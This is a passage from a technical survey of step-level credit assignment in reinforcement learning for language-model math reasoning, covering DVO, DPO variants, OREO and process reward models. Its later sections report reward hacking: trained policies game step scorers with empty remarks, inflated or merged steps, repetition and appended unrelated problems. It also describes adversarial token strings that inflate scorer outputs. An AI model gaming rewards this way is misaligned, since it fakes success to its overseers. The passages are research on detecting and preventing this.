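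Large-scale training on single runs does not require a critic either. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) trains on one run per task, without a group, and remained stable over thousands of updates and on large models. In the methods that Yang and colleagues surveyed, the critic only reduces noise in the policy's updates. Some other reinforcement learning methods improve the policy directly by following the critic's gradient, but this still takes too much computation with a critic the size of a language model and a vocabulary of 32,000 to 150,000 tokens.

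## Training the model directly on stored step values

A critic has to learn step values while the policy keeps changing. Some researchers avoid this by estimating the values once, storing them with a fixed set of solutions, and training the policy to match them by ordinary regression. This is offline training, because the policy generates no new solutions while it learns. Online methods such as PPO and GRPO keep collecting solutions from the latest policy. Offline training is simpler to run, but it needs a rule, such as the one provided by the soft Bellman equation, to convert a step's value into a target for how much more or less likely the policy should make that step.

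### The soft Bellman equation

Suppose that training rewards right answers but also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. For each step a that the policy π writes after a partial solution s, the penalty is

β · log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

The log-ratio is zero if the step is as likely as before, positive if it has become likelier and negative if it has become less likely. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Let π* be the best possible policy under this trade-off, and let V*(s) be its soft value, which is the reward it can expect after s minus the penalties still to come. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, adapt an older result to show that every step satisfies

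β · log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

Here s′ is the partial solution after the step. The step's reward, r(s, a), is zero except at the last step, where it equals the outcome reward R. The soft value of a finished solution is zero. The right-hand side is therefore the step's advantage, measured in soft values.

The equation comes from the best way to divide probability among the possible next steps. Moving probability towards steps with a high r(s, a) + V*(s′) raises the expected reward, but it also raises the penalty. The best compromise multiplies each step's reference probability by exp([r(s, a) + V*(s′)]/β) and then divides the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1. That sum is an average under the reference policy, and β times its logarithm is the soft value:

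V*(s) = β · log E_ref[ exp( [r(s, a) + V*(s′)] / β ) ]

Taking the logarithm of the ratio of each step's new probability to its old one gives the soft Bellman equation. Wang and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy and a value function are the optimal ones if they satisfy this equation for every partial solution and every possible next step. Training can therefore aim to satisfy the equation directly.

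### From the equation to a loss

Direct Value Optimization (DVO), the method of Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, does this with values estimated in advance. The derivation starts from soft Q-learning, which trains a function Q(s, a), the value of taking step a after s, by reducing a squared error:

½ · (Q(s, a) − [r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V̂(s′)])²

V̂ is the stored estimate of the value, and the term with π_ref accounts for the penalty. A language model needs no separate Q, because its own probabilities imply one:

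Q(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s)

Zhang and colleagues substitute this into the squared error and use the stored V̂(s) in place of V(s). Collecting the two logarithms gives the DVO loss for one step:

L = ½ · ( β · log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] − [r(s, a) + V̂(s′) − V̂(s)] )²

The loss is half the squared difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. Training needs only the policy and the frozen reference. This loss stops raising a step's probability once the log-ratio reaches its target, whereas the policy gradient keeps raising it as long as the step's advantage is positive.

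The next table uses the measured success rates for the counting problem as the stored values and sets β to 0.1, which worked best for DVO. The reward is zero at every step because the final answer is wrong.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Change | Target log-ratio | Target probability, compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restatement | 4/8 | 4/8 | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
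| 2. Good plan | 4/8 | 7/8 | +3/8 | +3.75 | 43 times likelier |
| 3. Miscount | 7/8 | 2/8 | −5/8 | −6.25 | about 500 times less likely |
| 4. Wrong answer | 2/8 | 0 | −2/8 | −2.5 | 12 times less likely |

### Targets the policy cannot reach

If the reference policy writes the good plan more than 1 time in 43, the target probability for step 2 exceeds 1. The probability of any one exact sentence is usually below 1 in 43, but the policy can word the same plan in many ways, and each wording would get a similar target.

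Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models with Direct Advantage Policy Optimization*, use nearly the same loss and prove that this problem is general. When the advantages come from the reference policy's own success rates, the target probabilities add up to more than 1 unless every advantage is zero. For example, if half of the possible second steps raise the success rate from 4/8 to 7/8 and the other half lower it to 1/8, the targets add up to about 21.

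The mismatch arises because a success rate is not a soft value. DVO's tree search averages plain rewards, so it measures how often the searching model succeeds and not how well the best policy could do. When R is 0 or 1, the exact soft value follows from the reference policy's success rate p:

V*(s) = β · log(1 − p + p · e^(1/β))

At β = 0.1, the success rates 4/8, 7/8 and 2/8 become soft values of 0.931, 0.987 and 0.861. The good plan should become only 1.75 times likelier and the miscount 3.5 times less likely. For these two steps, the multiplier is almost exactly the success rate after the step divided by the rate before it. The wrong answer in step 4 should become about 5,500 times less likely, because it turns a recoverable position into certain failure. DVO penalizes the miscount far more than the final step when it uses plain success rates, but exact soft values reverse that order.

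DVO's targets still have the right sign, which may be enough. Liu and colleagues treat their loss as a way to push probabilities in the right direction rather than to match the impossible targets. They prove that the best valid policy under this loss improves on the reference, unless the reference is already optimal. The proof assumes exact advantages and training data that cover every possible step. Their experiments use a β of 0.01 or 0.02. At 0.02, the target would make the good plan about 140 million times more likely.

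A small β also magnifies noise in the values. If one more of the eight continuations after the restatement had succeeded, the target would have made the restatement 3.5 times likelier instead of leaving its probability unchanged, even though the restatement adds nothing to the solution. For the good plan, the standard error of the advantage is 0.21, so an advantage one standard error lower or higher would give a target of about 5 or 350 instead of 43. Liu and colleagues reduce the effect of this noise by training only on partial solutions where the predicted values of the best and worst candidate steps differ by at least 0.1. With smaller differences, errors in their value model could easily reverse the order of the steps. A larger β would shrink the targets, but Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when β was above or below 0.1.

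### What DVO gained

Zhang and colleagues trained three models for three rounds each. In every round, the latest model worked on 10,000 mathematics problems, with only the final answers as supervision. For each problem, a tree search ran for up to 80 iterations, with at most five next steps at each point and eight steps in a solution. The search averaged rewards during backup, as ordinary tree search does. The researchers then trained the policy on four correct and four incorrect solutions from each tree, with a value for every step.

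The table compares DVO with four other offline methods by accuracy, in percent, on the GSM8K and MATH test sets. RFT (rejection-sampling fine-tuning) trains the model only on correct solutions. DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from pairs of a better and a worse solution, and Step-DPO learns from pairs of single steps. KTO learns from individual solutions marked good or bad.

| Training | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3 8B, MATH | Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | Llama 3 70B, MATH |
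|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 44.4 | 74.6 | 22.5 | 85.4 | 34.9 |
| RFT | 81.0 | 44.1 | 75.6 | 23.4 | 86.3 | 34.8 |
| DPO | 82.1 | 46.0 | 75.3 | 22.3 | 82.7 | 32.6 |
| KTO | 83.0 | 44.0 | 76.0 | 24.1 | 86.5 | 35.8 |
| Step-DPO | 82.0 | 45.7 | 76.6 | 23.3 | 87.7 | 36.7 |
| DVO | 85.2 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 26.5 | 90.7 | 40.3 |

DVO leads the best alternative by 1.6 to 4.0 points in every column. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the DVO scores were measured after three rounds of training, while the other methods appear to have used only the trees from the first round. Some of DVO's lead could therefore come from the new solutions in the two extra rounds. In a separate test on commonsense questions, with one round of training, DVO beat the best alternative by less than a point on two of the three familiar test sets and was slightly behind on the third.

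Two further comparisons used Llama 3 8B. Treating the whole solution as one step gave lower accuracy than valuing each step, but it still beat DPO. Exact values thus seem to help even when applied to whole solutions, and applying them to each step helps more. Values from tree search also worked better than those from a learned value model, which needs additional training. However, the search has to be thorough, because the model's accuracy fell noticeably when the values were inaccurate. Searches of more than 40 iterations generally gave better results. GSM8K was more sensitive to this than the harder MATH, perhaps because steps on easy problems differ less in value.

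These figures come from the preprint, whose baselines include no online methods. The version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 adds programming tasks and reports that DVO outperforms offline preference methods by 4% to 6%.

### What a pairwise comparison discards

DPO also follows from the soft Bellman equation. Adding the equation up over a whole solution gives

R = V*(s₀) + β · ℓ

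where s₀ is the problem alone and ℓ is the log-ratio of the entire solution. Two solutions to the same problem share V*(s₀), so it cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other. DPO therefore needs no values, only a label that records which solution is better. Its loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ℓ(preferred) − ℓ(rejected)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Step-level versions apply the same loss to two next steps that follow one partial solution. The next table shows three such pairs from the counting problem, with invented values for the alternative steps and DVO's targets at β = 0.1.

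| Partial solution | Preferred step | Rejected step | Target for preferred step | Target for rejected step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the good plan (7/8) | Correct count (8/8) | Miscount (2/8) | 3.5 times likelier | about 500 times less likely |
| After the good plan (7/8) | Correct count (8/8) | Same count, wordier (7/8) | 3.5 times likelier | unchanged |
| After the miscount (2/8) | Another wrong calculation (1/8) | Answers 35 (0) | 3.5 times less likely | 12 times less likely |

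The label is the same in all three rows, so a wrong count has no more weight than a difference in wording, where the preference might be due to one lucky continuation. In the last row, DPO favours a step that makes success less likely because the alternative makes it even less likely. The loss also has no finite target. If the same step is always preferred in the data, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens.

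DPO depends only on the gap between the two solutions, so it can lower the probability of both as long as the rejected one's falls faster. Zhang and colleagues observed this in training, where correct solutions became less likely under DPO but more likely under DVO. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a related asymmetry, in which DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones, and uses it to explain why DPO is sensitive to the quality of the fine-tuning before it.

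The original Step-DPO (2024) avoids some bad pairs by selecting which steps to compare. As *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it, the method keeps the correct steps up to the first mistake, then raises the probability of a correct next step and lowers that of the wrong one. This would include the first row of the table and exclude the other two. But it leaves out all the other steps, including the good plan. Full-Step-DPO instead scores all the steps with a process reward model and includes them in the loss.

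*GPO* (2025) proves that step-level DPO can in theory weight each step by exp(A/β), where A is the step's advantage, if the advantages determine the preferences. But DPO can recover the size of an advantage only if the data reflect it, for instance if a step wins more often when its lead is larger. A fixed dataset in which the step with the higher estimate always wins records only the order of the steps in each pair. *CPL* (2024) includes the sizes by adding the estimated advantages to the DPO loss, because the gap in advantage varies so much between pairs.

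SVPO, the method of Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, lies between these approaches. A tree search estimates the value of each step, and the step with the higher value becomes the preferred one. The policy also has a small additional output layer that predicts values. The loss has three parts:

- the DPO loss on the pair of steps,
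- a penalty if the predicted value of the preferred step does not exceed the other's by a set margin,
- the squared difference between the policy's gap, β · [ℓ(preferred) − ℓ(rejected)], and the gap in predicted values.

The last part makes the target finite again, but it can still be very large. Predicted values lie between −1 and 1, so a gap can be at most 2. At β = 0.1, the relative odds of the two steps can therefore change by a factor of up to e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

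Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately on DeepSeekMath 7B, which could run Python code during its solutions.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked solutions | 77.7% | 56.9% |
| DPO on whole solutions | 78.9% | 57.1% |
| SVPO without the squared difference | 80.2% | 58.3% |
| SVPO | 81.7% | 59.5% |

Moving from whole solutions to steps gains about 1.3 points, and tying the policy to the predicted values gains about as much again.

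Chen and colleagues also used the value layer at test time to guide a search that keeps the three best partial solutions at each stage. This reached 67.2% on MATH. When they trained the value layer only on pairs, without the numerical values from the tree, the result fell to 56.7%. They explain that the layer had learned to compare steps that follow the same partial solution but not steps that follow different ones.

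### Learning the values from stored outcomes

Tree search has to generate many solutions before training can start. OREO, which Wang and colleagues introduced two months before the DVO preprint, can use any stored set of solutions with known outcomes. It trains a separate value model together with the policy. Adding up the soft Bellman equation from position t to the end of a solution gives

V*(sₜ) = R − β · Σᵢ₍ᵢ≥ₜ₎ log [π*(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_ref(aᵢ | sᵢ)]

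The value model learns to predict the right-hand side, with the current policy in place of π*. The policy learns to close the remaining gap, but each position's loss changes only the probability of the action at that position, so early and late positions have similar weight. The values therefore include the penalty, as the theory requires, and don't depend on success rates from a search. But OREO has the usual difficulties of training a critic. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) describes a similar method that also uses a separate value model.

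| Training | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked solutions | 73.5% | 47.5% | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9% | 50.3% | 83.6% | 47.2% |
| DPO | 74.4% | 49.2% | 82.4% | 47.2% |
| KTO | 73.4% | 48.3% | 82.5% | 46.9% |
| OREO | 77.3% | 52.5% | 85.9% | 49.2% |

OREO leads by about 2 points in each column. On household tasks in ALFWorld, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with OREO succeeded 80.7% of the time in familiar environments and 79.1% in new ones, compared with 79.3% and 68.7% for rejection sampling. By default, OREO treats each token as an action. A version that treats each step as an action did about equally well and was slightly better on GSM8K, possibly because averaging over a step hides some of the value model's errors. A version that enforced the equation only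 for the solution as a whole did worse.

Wang and colleagues also compared the value model's advantages with those implied by the trained policy, β times the log-ratio. The two should be equal if the soft Bellman equation holds. In one word problem, the false step "Betty now has $50 + $30 = $80" lowered the predicted value from 0.816 to 0.385, an advantage of −0.431, but the policy's implied advantage was much closer to zero. Their examples generally followed this pattern, and on a harder problem the policy even favoured the wrong step when the value model didn't. The policy therefore moves only part of the way to its targets in practice. This may limit the damage from extreme targets, but the policy also learns less about its steps than the stored values contain. Wang and colleagues suspect that a single output layer cannot represent these differences as well as a value model that reads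 the whole text, including the new step.

Stored values can also serve as weights instead of targets. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) learns values from an agent's recorded steps, then trains the policy to imitate those steps, giving more weight to steps with higher advantages. This weighting can make the policy imitate good steps more strongly, but it doesn't specify how unlikely a bad step should be.

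### How stored data ages

Stored values become outdated as the policy changes. Even if the model learns during training to recover reliably from the miscount, the stored target still makes that step about 500 times less likely. The policy may also start to generate steps that are absent from the data, which offline training cannot reward or correct.

In theory, OREO is less exposed to the first problem. Its target is the soft value of the best policy, which changes only if the reference policy or β changes, so the equation applies to old solutions as well as new ones. But the policy is guaranteed to be optimal only if the equation holds for every possible step, and the loss measures violations only on stored steps.

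The usual remedy is to alternate between collecting data and training. DVO ran three rounds, each beginning with new searches by the latest policy. OREO's accuracy kept rising over three rounds, while rejection sampling's had begun to level off by the third. Liu and colleagues ran two rounds on the same 7,500 MATH problems. On the MATH test set, Skywork-Math-Llama rose from 41.9% to 46.9% and then 50.5%. Qwen2-Math-7B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, gained only about a point per round, from 74.5% to 75.4% and then 76.4%. None of these experiments separates the benefit of fresh data from that of training for longer.

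Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, renew the data for step-level DPO in every round. Their model has two parts. A planner writes a short description of the next step, and an executor writes the step itself. Both learn from pairs. In each round, the current model attempts about 3,000 problems and writes two candidates at each of four points in a solution. The researchers estimate the success rate g after each candidate from eight continuations, usually with a 1.5-billion-parameter model to save time, and keep the pair only if

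log g(preferred) − log g(rejected) > 0.4

The preferred candidate must therefore succeed about 1.5 times as often as the other. Xiong and colleagues argue that rough estimates are good enough because DPO uses only the order of the candidates. They also correct the estimates for differences between the small model and the main one.

The threshold depends on a ratio, however, so it is strict for promising solutions and lenient for poor ones. A pair with success rates of 100% and 75% fails the test, while one with rates of 2/8 and 1/8 passes. If the estimates behaved like plain counts, two candidates that both had a true success rate of 10% would pass about 64% of the time. Chance alone would then decide which one was preferred, and fresh data would not remove this noise.

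With models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the method did better than imitation, outcome-based reinforcement learning and other preference methods given the same amount of data. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the planner from that of the step-level training.

Offline and online training are also more alike than they sound. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) notes that generating long solutions takes so much compute that large-scale reinforcement learning always trains partly on solutions from older versions of the policy. The usual correction multiplies each sample by the probability ratio used in PPO, which can let a few samples dominate an update. The paper studies losses that omit this ratio and work well on stale data. DVO's squared error also omits the ratio.

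In the conference version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues compare DVO directly with online GRPO. They describe DVO as more sample-efficient and competitive in accuracy, so the advantage of training on stored step values is efficiency rather than higher accuracy.

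## Step scores used as rewards, and how models exploit them

Critics, sampled continuations and stored values all divide credit among steps for reaching a fixed goal, a correct final answer. Errors in the values can slow or bias learning, but they do not change the goal. Step scores can also be included in the reward itself, which trains the policy to produce steps that score highly as well as correct answers. This may change the goal, and a policy that gets high step scores with wrong answers may earn more reward than one that solves the problems, which researchers call reward hacking.

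### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. One of their examples is an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It received a bonus for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Their remedy, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and rewards only the change:

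extra reward = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state after the action. (The general formula multiplies Φ(s′) by a discount factor, which is 1 in this setting.) Riding in a circle now earns nothing. Over a solution with T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If every finished solution has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the problem. All solutions to that problem gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy stays the same, even if the potentials are badly wrong. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward preserves the best policy in every environment.

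If the measured success rates in the counting problem are used as potentials, the extra rewards are the four advantages, which add up to −4/8. Suppose a faulty scorer puts the potential after the miscount at 8/8 instead of 2/8. The extra reward for the miscount is then +1/8 and the extra reward for the final step is −8/8, but the total is still −4/8.

Later rewards cancel the miscount's undeserved bonus only if they count toward that step's credit. The credit for a step is then the final reward minus the potential before the step, R − Φ(s). PPO computes the same quantity from a critic at λ = 1, so the safe use of shaping can reduce noise but does not by itself identify the good steps. If each step receives only its own reward, the credit is finer-grained, but the undeserved bonus remains.

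The guarantee also fails if a learned scorer sets the potential of finished solutions. The total reward then includes the scorer's rating of the whole text, and the policy can raise it by writing whatever the scorer rates highly.

### Why summed scores fail

Process reward models usually score each step by itself, for correctness or for value. These scores do not cancel when added up, so summing them rewards a solution for having more steps. The table compares four ways of combining invented scores between 0 and 1.

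| Solution | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps, each 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Four steps, one of them wrong: 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| The same four steps and ten trivial ones at 0.9 | 11.9 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| A single empty remark at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The sum of the step scores ranks the wrong solution above the sound one, and padding makes the gap much wider. The average ranks the sound solution higher, but padding still offsets most of the drop in score caused by the error. The minimum depends only on the worst step, so padding can't raise it. But the minimum, the product and the average all rank the empty remark first, because it contains nothing to mark wrong.

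Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, bring the minimum into training. Researchers already used it to choose among finished solutions, and Cheng and colleagues argue that training should pursue the same objective. In their method, PURE, the return from step t of an n-step solution with scores r₁, …, rₙ is

G(t) = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if step t is the worst step or comes before it, otherwise 0

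Earlier steps share the worst step's score because they led to it, while later steps could not have changed the minimum. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

With T = 0.1, as in the experiments, the scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 become about 0.001, 0.001, 0.199 and 0.001, so nearly all of the reward is assigned to the worst step. The researchers' own scorer, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K's human labels, gave wrong steps negative scores, so a solution with a mistake usually received a penalty.

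One solution from training had three planning steps followed by six solving steps, several of which were wrong. Summing the step scores made the planning steps more likely and the wrong solving steps less likely, so the policy could earn more reward by planning and never solving. Using the minimum score instead made all nine steps less likely, with the largest drop for the first wrong step.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the step scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at update 25. By update 80, its average on five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum step score instead, the model reached 49.3% on step scores alone, compared with 48.3% on outcome rewards alone. Runs with step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH-500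 in about 30% as many updates as runs with outcome rewards.

The best result, 53.3%, came from adding outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems. Its 5-point lead over outcome rewards alone is less reliable than it looks, because 4.5 of those points come from one small contest set, AMC 2023. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods differ by 0.6 points on average. The scores also come from the best checkpoint in each run.

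### How training collapses

Reward hacking started later with the minimum, but it still happened. In every run that used only step scores, the policy eventually exploited them, at about update 270 for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The reward rose while accuracy fell sharply, and the policy began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right, so the score for such a remark cannot depend on whether a solution follows. This failure is in the last row of the table above. Outcome rewards for some of the problems prevented it.

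Cheng and colleagues ran into a different fault when they subtracted an average score per step as the baseline. A solution with more steps had more subtracted, even if its total reward was the same, so the policy learned to write everything as one very long step.

Outcome checks didn't prevent every collapse either. A run that combined them with doubled step rewards broke down at update 365. Up to update 360, no answer that the checker marked correct was highly repetitive or cut off at the length limit. Some were at update 361, and within five updates the policy had learned to repeat itself and accuracy collapsed. The checker assessed only the final answer, and the step scorer's training data contained no such repetition. Giving these answers a reward of zero did not help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

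### Progress measured by another model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward the change that a step makes instead of its absolute score. They measure the change with a second model, the prover, which continues the solution from before and after the step. A process advantage verifier is a model that learns to predict this change. In the notation of Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, adapted slightly, the score of a step is

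V_policy(after) + α · [V_prover(after) − V_prover(before)]

The weight α sets how much the prover's progress counts. The prover has to differ from the policy, because the policy's own change in value would only repeat the advantage that training already uses. The prover should also be neither too weak nor too strong, because its success rate barely changes from one step to the next if it almost always fails or almost always repairs a mistake.

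Over a whole solution, the prover's changes cancel as potentials do. But the method gives each step only its own change, so the prover can affect which steps the policy prefers. Suppose one step leaves the policy with a 7/8 chance of success and the prover's chance unchanged, while another leaves the policy with a 5/8 chance and raises the prover's by 2/8. At α = 2, the first scores 0.875 and the second 1.125, so training favours the second step even though the policy currently does worse from it. This is reasonable if the policy can learn to finish what the prover finishes, but harmful if it can't.

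Setlur and colleagues report that, for Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with these scores was five to six times as sample-efficient as training on outcome rewards, and over 6% more accurate. The labels also seem to carry more information about individual steps. Lee and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter process reward model trained on labels that include the prover's progress scored 49.6 on PRMBench, the test of step errors, compared with 38.8 for one trained on plain success rates. The progress labels required 2.4 times as many generated tokens but only 17% more time, because the prover was small.

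### Step rewards from outcome labels

PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), needs no step labels and no continuations. It trains a second language model, π_φ, to recognise right answers and reads step rewards from its probabilities. The reward for token aₜ after partial solution sₜ is

rₜ = β · log [π_φ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)]

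where π_ref is a frozen reference model. Training adjusts π_φ so that the sum of these rewards over a solution, passed through the logistic function, predicts whether the answer is right. The outcome labels come from the solutions that the policy is writing anyway, so the scorer can keep learning as the policy changes.

The weakness is that the labels constrain only the sum of the step rewards. Suppose the rewards for the failed counting solution should add up to −2, which corresponds to a 12% chance of being right. Rewards of 0, +1, −3 and 0 for the four steps add up to −2 and penalize the miscount, but rewards of −2, 0, 0 and 0 have the same sum and penalize the restatement instead.

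In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (April 2026), Gao, Chen and colleagues described this as a mismatch between training, which fits the total score, and reinforcement learning, which uses the individual step scores. They trained scorers on solutions in one format and tested them on ProcessBench, whose solutions are in a different format. Scorers trained on totals were poor at finding the first error. The smallest scored 25.4, although it was nearly as good as the alternatives at choosing among complete solutions in the format it was trained on.

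Their replacement keeps the same probability ratios but trains the scorer at every token. The scorer averages the log-ratios up to that token and learns to predict the final outcome from the average. The next table compares the two kinds of scorer, then gives the average accuracy of policies on five sets of mathematics problems. The last column shows results for GRPO combined with credit from the new scorer.

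| Model | ProcessBench F1, trained on totals | ProcessBench F1, trained at every token | GRPO | PRIME | GRPO with new scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 33.5% | 34.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 9.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% |

PRIME scored less than a point above GRPO on the Qwen models and slightly below it on the Llama models. The new scorer added 2 to 3 points on Qwen and almost nothing on Llama. Gao and colleagues also used the scorer to adjust the probabilities of likely tokens that the policy had not generated, which added another 0.1 to 1.4 points.

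The repair is also incomplete. The new scorer is trained on one outcome copied to every position, the same target that leads critics to predict nearly flat values. Training also fits the averaged log-ratio, but reinforcement learning uses the change in its sum. Gao and colleagues point out that this change is neither a change in the probability of success nor an unbiased estimate of the future reward. Their experiments kept the outcome reward as part of the policy's credit, so the scorer was never the only measure of success.

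### Splitting, merging and appending

How a policy exploits step scores depends on the formula that combines them. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to write out a check of each step and then give a verdict on the whole solution. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with several reward formulas. One was

reward = 0.4 · (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 · (verdict on the solution)

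The policy responded with step inflation, breaking simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at update 80 but took 39 at update 270, splitting plain additions over several lines. If two steps are wrong in each version, the share of correct steps rises from 89% to 95% even though the reasoning is no better.

Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The policy responded by putting the entire solution into a single step, which could earn the full reward instead of a fraction of it.

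A third exploit arose without step scores, when the reward was the judge's verdict alone and nothing restricted the format. The policy attempted the problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the judge approved the solution to the added problem. Training rewards reached the maximum while accuracy on the test problems fell to near zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one marked answer and no text after it.

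With that restriction, their best policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. The policy received only the judge's final verdict, so this is evidence for having the judge reason about each step before deciding, but not for step rewards. Step verdicts did help in a more limited role, under a rule that cancelled the credit of steps judged wrong in approved solutions and of steps judged right in rejected ones. This rule averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, it also led to step inflation, because the judge caught few errors in very long solutions.

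### Attacking the scorers directly

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available process reward models from two families, Skywork and Qwen, in three ways, each putting more pressure on the scorer than the last. For Skywork's scorers, which estimate the chance of success, the researchers used the score after the last step. For Qwen's scorer, which looks for wrong steps, they used the lowest step score.

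They began by editing existing solutions. Rewording a solution or changing its length had almost no effect on the scores, as it should with a good scorer. But damaging the logic often had little effect too. Inserting a made-up assumption lowered Qwen's average score by 0.78 but Skywork's by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered Qwen's score by just 0.07 and Skywork's by 0.20, so both scorers could approve a solution without being given the question.

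The researchers then searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. With 100 added tokens, the average score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 0.24 to 0.95 on eight solutions. The same tokens raised it from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions to other problems. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". On the new problems, the average score from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model rose by only 0.06, and the score from Qwen's model did not rise.

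Qwen's scorer resisted this search, but it could still be exploited through ordinary training. In the last test, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, with step scores as its only reward. With Qwen's scorer, the policy learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates, and accuracy fell to zero. With Skywork's small model, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

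To measure how much of the second policy's gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy, so rewording removed 43% of the gain. The remaining 57% was not a gain in correct reasoning either, since few of the answers were right.

AIME problems are far too hard for a model of this size, so the policy almost never wrote a correct solution and the scorers had little good work to reward. The experiment shows that a policy will find and exploit a scorer's faults without adversarial intent. It doesn't show how often this would happen on problems the policy can sometimes solve.

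DeepSeek had given up on process reward models a year earlier. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on the model that popularised outcome-only training for long reasoning, lists them among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is right is difficult, since labels from models were unsatisfactory and human labelling does not scale. Third, using a learned scorer encourages reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considered process reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. In the later experiments, policies exploited both the definition of a step and the scorer's mistakes, which closely fits the first and third reasons.

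### Letting the outcome check decide first

One response to these failures is to use step scores only when the outcome check gives no signal. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) addresses groups in which every answer is wrong, which give GRPO nothing to learn from. Before training, 46% of MATH problems produced such a group for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 42% for a 7-billion-parameter one. VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers and switches to step scores when all the answers are wrong, so step scores can never outweigh a right answer in the same group.

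The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for the smaller model, calculated from the individual results. The process reward model was Qwen's.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcomes only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Outcomes only (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
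| VeriGate's step credit on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

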